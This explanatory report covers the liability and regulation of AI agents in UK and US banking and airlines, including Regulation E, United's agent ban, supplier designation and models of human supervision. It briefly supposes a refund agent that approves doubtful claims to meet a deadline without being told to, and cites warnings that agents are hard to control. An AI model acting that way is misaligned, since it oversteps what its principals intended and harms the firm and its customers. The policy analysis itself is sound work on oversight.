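Lawyers and banks disagree about how settled the law is. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says it is unclear how existing rules apply to payments by agents. In January, Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could "dramatically increase" what banks owe under the act, which may help explain why banks rewrote their terms. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial services lawyers expect litigation.

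In August, before the banks acted, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked the House financial services committee to monitor how the law applies to agents. The center also opposed legal exemptions for companies that use AI, arguing that they would move the cost of misconduct onto "the people hurt by it". That objection applies at least as well to a contract that makes a customer pay for a break-in at her agent's provider. Even if the term is unenforceable, a customer who reads that she is liable may never ask for her money back.

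Businesses are less protected because the act covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. A café owner whose agent sends the rent to the wrong account would have to rely on her contracts and other law.

She could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Meta advertised Muse with coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and price drops, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Those terms seem to describe problems with purchases, and it is unclear whether they cover a mistaken bank transfer. Even if they did, a customer who lost $3,000 would still be short $2,000.

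### United's ban on booking agents

On 11 November, United Airlines barred personal AI agents from booking tickets on its site or through travel agencies without its permission. It cited security, since travellers who share passwords may expose personal information, and agents may buy the wrong ticket or spend a customer's frequent-flyer miles. The airline also said agents could break federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. For example, passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items.

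The check-in rule is a good reason to stop an agent from making that declaration, but a weak reason to stop it from buying a ticket weeks earlier, because the passenger could still check in herself. The security argument does apply to purchases, but it doesn't justify extending the ban to assistants that work under a traveller's supervision.

United also wants to deal with its customers directly. "I don't want to create another middleman," its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the day before the announcement, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that AI companies could eventually ask to be paid for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, added that flight searches cost airlines money,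 so a surge of automated searches would be expensive.

A customer who ignores United's ban on unauthorized AI agents may lose her booking. The airline says it will cancel without notice any reservations that such agents make or change, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Bookings made before 11 November are exempt.

Other airlines have set different rules for agents. Southwest lets ChatGPT search its flights but sends customers to its own website to pay, so no agent needs their passwords. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in some circumstances, although National Law Review lists Delta among the companies that have shut agents out.

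Few customers book or order through agents so far. United has detected relatively few reservations by agents. At Uber, agents accounted for about 500 food orders and four rides in a week with 320 million trips and deliveries. The bans therefore cost these companies little now, but the cost will grow if customers come to expect agents to work everywhere.

### When the agent belongs to the firm

A firm is less able to pass on the loss when its own agent makes the mistake. If a bank's agent sends $900 from a customer's account instead of $90, that is probably an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E requires the bank to correct. Citigroup's new terms exclude its own AI tools, so customers take on no extra liability by using them.

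The firm may still struggle to prevent such mistakes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user of an agent sets the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it. If an airline tells a refund agent to clear the backlog by Friday, the agent might approve doubtful claims without being told to, because that is faster than checking them.

The cause may also lie with a supplier. The model's developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not how the airline will use it. The company that built the refund product knows more than the developer about that use, but less about the model. The airline knows its passengers and rules but may never hear about a weakness that the other two have found. Some faults appear only when all the parts work together, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

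Reed and colleagues propose that the firm using the agent should remain primarily responsible, but that regulation should also cover developers and other suppliers according to what they know and can control. This would give a developer a stronger reason to warn the airline. It could also lead to long disputes about whose fault an error was, and a passenger shouldn't have to wait for her refund until they are settled. The airline can pay her first and then claim from its suppliers, if its contracts allow it.

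### Three ways to supervise an agent

Firms usually promise that a person will oversee the agent. This can mean that the person approves each action in advance, watches the agent and can stop it, or reviews its actions afterwards. Most UK financial firms that use agents still leave the final decision to a person.

Having a person approve each action beforehand gives the most protection but needs the most staff. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, such as refunds and address changes, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The reviews take about 333 hours a day, so the bank needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of those, 30 of the 100 errors still get through each day.

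Each reviewer sees about 240 actions a day, of which only two or three are wrong, so attention is likely to slip. Reed and colleagues say the firm is responsible for using training and better processes to keep people from rubber-stamping an AI's suggestions. A busy manager may make the problem worse by halving the review time to one minute per action. The bank would then need only 21 reviewers, but if they caught 50% of the errors, 50 would get through each day instead of 30.

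With live supervision, one person might watch all 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day. That is about one every three seconds, too fast to read, so she has to rely on totals and alarms. This works for sudden, large faults. If the agent starts doubling every refund at 10 am and an alarm lets her stop it after 12 minutes, about 250 customers receive too much. Without her, the agent would issue 8,750 wrong refunds by 5 pm. But she would probably never notice 100 unrelated errors spread across the day.

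Reviewing actions afterwards is the cheapest option. Two or three people could check a random 5%, or 500 actions. That sample would contain about five of the 100 errors, and reviewers would catch three or four of them. Because the money would already have moved, the sample would mainly be useful for measuring how often the agent makes errors.

Even that measurement depends on the reviewers. If they find an average of 3.5 errors in each day's 500 actions, the agent's error rate appears to be 0.7%. Since they miss 30% of the errors, the true rate is 0.7% ÷ 0.7, or 1%. A bank that doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch will underestimate its agent's error rate.

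The 70% catch rate here is an assumption, and a bank shouldn't rely on it. The bank can measure its own rate by planting known errors among real cases, including on busy days, as suggested earlier for pilots, while making sure the planted actions never take effect. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%.

The bank can also choose more carefully which actions people check. Suppose the 500 riskiest actions, such as large refunds and payments to new accounts, contain 40 of the 100 errors. If the same two or three people reviewed those actions before they took effect, they would stop 28 errors. The bank would still need to check a small random sample of the rest, because it may be wrong about which actions are risky.

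Hard limits on the agent keep working when reviewers are tired. If separate software rejects every refund above $500, no single wrong refund can cost the bank more than $500. But 100 wrong refunds of $500 in one day would still cost it $50,000, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

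## Which suppliers regulators oversee

A bank can limit what its own agent does, but it has little say over how the model's supplier tests its service or recovers from an outage. UK financial regulators can now set rules directly for a few suppliers, which the law calls critical third parties. By late November 2026 the Treasury had given nine companies this status, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How the Treasury chooses a supplier

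The Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Thomas calls this a narrow test in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Losing a model that screened payments at most large banks might meet it, but losing one that sorts a single bank's disputes would not, even though it would harm that bank's customers.

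The process usually starts with a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The supplier then has three months to respond, and the Treasury has up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury then tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because more detailed rules apply to those.

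The regime took effect on 1 January 2025 but covered no suppliers until 13 July 2026, when the designations of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle took effect. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

The second group supplies more specialised services. For example, BlackRock's Aladdin platform helps financial institutions manage investments, and Form3 handles payments. Their inclusion suggests that a supplier doesn't have to be a technology giant if the financial system depends on its software. For a model provider, work in payments would probably count for more than many employees using a chat assistant.

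### What a designated supplier has to do

Designated suppliers must follow six general rules, including one to deal with regulators openly and cooperatively. They must also meet eight specific requirements, which cover governance, risk management, supply chains, cyber resilience, system changes, mapping of each service's dependencies, incidents, and termination of services.

Thomas explains that a supplier must assess its own compliance within three months of designation and then every year, and give its financial customers a summary. It must also test whether it could keep material services running in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its incident response each year with a sample of customers. When an incident occurs, it sends initial, intermediate and final reports to the regulators and affected firms.

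The regulators can make further rules, demand information, commission independent reviews and take enforcement action. They can also demand information from other companies in the supplier's group. This matters because the Treasury designates particular legal entities, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, but the engineers who know why a service failed may work for the American parent.

Amazon's outage in October 2025 shows what these duties might add. It affected Lloyds and Halifax, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for one part of the recovery, and rehearsing a severe failure might have revealed that gap beforehand. A rehearsal would have been less likely to reveal the original fault, which depended on unusual timing between two copies of a program.

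### What stays with the bank

Designating a supplier does not reduce a bank's duties. The bank still has to investigate its suppliers, plan how to leave them and keep important services within the limits it has set for disruption. The Treasury told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter, quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, that designation implies no judgement on a service's "quality, security or reliability". Regulators' oversight of Amazon is therefore not a reason for a bank to choose it.

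Individual executives are also accountable. Under the UK's senior managers regime, a bank must say which executive is responsible for each main area of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

When AI causes harm, it can be hard to say which executive is answerable. The head of operations may have asked for a tool that sorts disputes, the head of technology may have connected it, and the head of risk may have approved it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for clearer guidance on who in a firm should answer for harm caused through AI, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.

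The standard for reasonable steps may also change. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a person to check every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). An executive would therefore have a weak defence if the only safeguard was a supervisor with three seconds to check each refund. Evidence of tested limits, regular sampling and a working fallback would be stronger.

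### Whether a model sold through a designated cloud is covered

Many banks get their models from a cloud provider, so some models may already fall under the regime. For a model to be covered, the company that sells the service must be designated and the service must be systemic. The second condition follows from HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which says oversight does not extend to a supplier's wider operations. The designation regulations list companies, not services, so they don't show whether Microsoft's or Amazon's model services are included. The table gives the probable position for a bank's dispute sorter.

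| How the bank gets the model | Is the seller designated? | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, through Google Cloud | Yes | Covered if the service is systemic |
| An OpenAI model, through Microsoft's cloud | Yes | Microsoft's service covered if it is systemic, but OpenAI not directly |
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | No | Not covered |
| A vendor's software that uses any of these | Usually not | Vendor not covered, though a cloud service underneath may be |

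Regulators are best placed to oversee Gemini because Google both develops the model and sells it through a designated company. They could ask Google's other companies for information about the model.

Regulators would have to work through Amazon to oversee the Claude models it sells. The rules require a designated supplier to manage its dependence on companies that are essential to a systemic service. If Amazon's model service were systemic, Anthropic would probably be one of those companies. Amazon might then have to plan for a sudden withdrawal like Fable 5's in June. It could have told customers in advance which substitute it would offer and how much capacity it had, although it could not have kept Fable 5 running.

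Oversight is therefore somewhat arbitrary. Two banks could send the same disputes to the same version of Claude, but regulators might have direct powers over only one of the two companies selling them access. A public statement on whether cloud companies' model services count as systemic would remove much of the uncertainty without requiring another designation.

### Whether the service works and whether its answers are right

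The regime mainly addresses whether a service stays available and recovers quickly. It is less suited to the silent degradation described earlier, in which a model still answers every request but an update makes more of its answers wrong.

Regulators could argue that a service giving many wrong answers has failed. The requirement to control changes might also apply to the update. But the rules set no acceptable error rate for a model, and the provider often can't know which answers are wrong. For example, it may take weeks to become clear whether a disputed payment was fraudulent, and then only in the bank's own records.

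Banks must therefore still check the answers themselves, under the model validation rules described earlier. Those rules apply to each bank separately, but many banks may use the same model. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. A bank can't detect such shared errors from its own results, and the duties on critical third parties do not require anyone to compare results across banks.

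### The argument over waiting

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted AI-specific stress tests, practical guidance from the FCA, and the designation of the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. An FCA official had told the committee that existing rules gave the regulator enough "bite" without new ones for AI.

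The Bank rejected the criticism on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, its surveys and its meetings with firms. She said the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and using simulations with foreign authorities to study when trading agents might all act alike.

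This fairly answers the charge of inactivity but only partly meets the committee's request. In *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, the committee's chair, Hillier, wanted to know whether firms could withstand a widespread AI outage. A test that required several banks to work without their main model for a day could show whether a bank still has enough people to sort its disputes by hand, which a simulation of trading agents cannot show.

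The committee had a stronger case on designation. The powers to designate suppliers had been in force for 15 months when Breeden replied, and the Treasury had not used them. Hillier said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The Treasury has since designated the large cloud providers, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models.

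Breeden wrote in the letter that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. In July, Hillier said only that "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms.

The designation process is slow, which is one reason to act now. If the Treasury wrote to a model provider in early January 2027, it might not decide whether to designate the provider until July, and the provider's first self-assessment would be due in October. During those nine months, banks could come to depend on the provider's models for important work. Replacing a model would not restart the process, because designation applies to the company.

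Designation would also give banks information that few could negotiate on their own, including incident reports and a summary of the provider's self-assessment. It would close the gap for banks that buy directly from a developer. An independent review commissioned by the FCA, also described by HSF Kramer, forecasts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030.

The main argument against designating AI suppliers is that they may not yet meet the legal test. In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, concluded that firms had not adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could increase rapidly. The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. If it included every provider that firms found useful, regulators would have less time to oversee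 those whose failure could stop payments.

Designation could also give banks false comfort, since it would do little about wrong answers from the models. Compliance would be easier for OpenAI or Google than for a small developer, although a small developer is unlikely to meet the test for designation.

The case for designating a particular model provider depends on how much firms rely on its models for critical work, and published data, including the regulators' survey, don't show this. Regulators should soon have better evidence. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to file a standard register of their important suppliers, and the PRA has said it will use the registers to help decide which suppliers to recommend for designation. If the registers show that several large banks run payments through one developer's models, it would be hard to justify not designating that developer.

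### What the Bank's 2026 stability reports say

The Bank of England's two *Financial Stability Reports* of 2026 present frontier AI mainly as a cyber and operational risk. In July, the Bank said that progress since December had significantly increased this risk, because the newest models are better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses, but they then have more to fix. According to UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade association, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them across 281 projects. Each fix, or patch, is a change that can go wrong, as CrowdStrike's did. If a bank installs 100 patches a month and one in 500 causes an outage, it will have between two and three outages a year on average. At 500 patches a month and the same failure rate, it would have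 12, and more if testing were rushed.

The July report set out three scenarios. In the best one, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but firms may rely on a handful of frontier AI providers for their cyber defence, which the Bank called a possible new channel of concentration risk. In the middle one, large firms cope, but trouble at a smaller shared supplier spreads to many of them. This could happen without a successful attack if the supplier shut down its service as a precaution. In the worst one, attackers gain powerful tools quickly and weaknesses accumulate faster than firms can fix them.

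In the middle scenario, a small shared supplier might never meet the legal test for designation. The Bank said authorities should also consider how resilient such suppliers need to be. UK Finance took this to mean that critical third party status "is not the boundary of what matters".

By November, the Bank of England was also concerned about control of the models. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. The report also concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The regulators had begun overseeing Microsoft and Google in July.

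Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after release. Such tests would examine how a model behaves, which the supplier regime largely does not cover. No general UK law requires them. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in how the country regulates AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

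### Reporting failures and near misses

From 18 March 2027, banks, insurers and larger credit unions will have to report operational incidents in a standard form and in stages. If an incident began at a critical third party, the PRA expects separate reports from the supplier and the affected firms. For example, a cloud company might report a two-hour fault, while a bank reports that clearing the backlog took two days. If the failure began at OpenAI or Anthropic, regulators would receive the banks' reports but could not require one from the developer under this regime.

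An outage is easier to recognise as an operational incident than a model ranking 300 real frauds as minor, especially if the model stays online and the bank notices the errors only gradually. If an employee corrects all 300 before any customer loses money, the bank has had a near miss but may see no incident to report.

Reports of near misses would be particularly useful for AI because the same model may be making the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose five banks each catch a few disputes in which the model overlooked a stolen phone. Each bank might think its own cases too minor to mention, but a regulator with all five reports could warn the banks that had not noticed the problem. Aviation has long relied on such reports. European rules require pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. To do the same, finance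 would need a definition of a near miss narrow enough that banks didn't report every bad draft, and a record of which model version was involved.

### How the EU and the US oversee suppliers

The European Union designated suppliers earlier and in larger numbers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and regulators named 19 critical technology providers that November, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025). The 19 include the large cloud companies, IBM, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

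The EU started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The UK made its first designations before its own standard registers were due. The EU had better data, but A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who’s Missing?* notes that its list omitted suppliers involved in some of the most disruptive incidents of the previous 18 months.

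European supervisors can inspect a designated provider and fine it for withholding information, but they mostly use recommendations to tell it what to improve. UK regulators can write binding rules. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies, some of which it had designated through European subsidiaries. In its first round, the UK also designated regional companies instead of their American parents, and three of the four are not registered in the UK. UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to coordinate oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), which should help when one outage affects banks in both London and Frankfurt.

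The EU also regulates some decisions made using AI models. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A lender in Dublin that built a credit score on a rented model would have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements address more directly than DORA's whether the model's answers are sound. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the simplifying law discussed under aviation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The dispute sorter would probably fall outside them, since it doesn't decide who gets credit.

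The United States has no list of critical suppliers equivalent to either of these. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking regulators examine clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. Sorting disputes could plausibly count as clerical work, so regulators may be able to examine a model provider without designating it first. But the power applies to services performed for a particular bank, and was not designed to show how many banks would lose the same model at once.

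### Whether aviation has an equivalent

Aviation has no close equivalent to finance's supplier oversight for the companies that provide airlines' commercial IT. Safety regulators approve aircraft makers and maintenance organisations, but the company behind a booking assistant or refund agent usually sells ordinary business software. If that software fails, the regulator deals mainly with the airline.

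The UK may partly change this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. The bill builds on 2018 cybersecurity rules that already cover large airlines and airports, so an airline's supplier could in principle qualify. According to a UK government policy paper, regulators would have to consult a supplier before designating it, and designated suppliers would have to meet legal cybersecurity requirements.

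A crew-tracking system like the one that held up Delta's recovery in 2024 would be a much better candidate than Air India's customer assistant. Even then, the bill focuses on security, so it would do little about a secure model that gave a passenger the wrong baggage allowance or left a restriction out of a maintenance summary.

Airlines may benefit indirectly from the financial regime because they use some of the same cloud companies. If regulators make Amazon rehearse its recovery from a major failure, an airline that shares a data centre with a bank could be back online sooner. But the duty to report incidents to customers applies only when those customers are financial firms. After an outage that hit both, the bank would receive Amazon's three reports, while the airline would receive only what its contract required.
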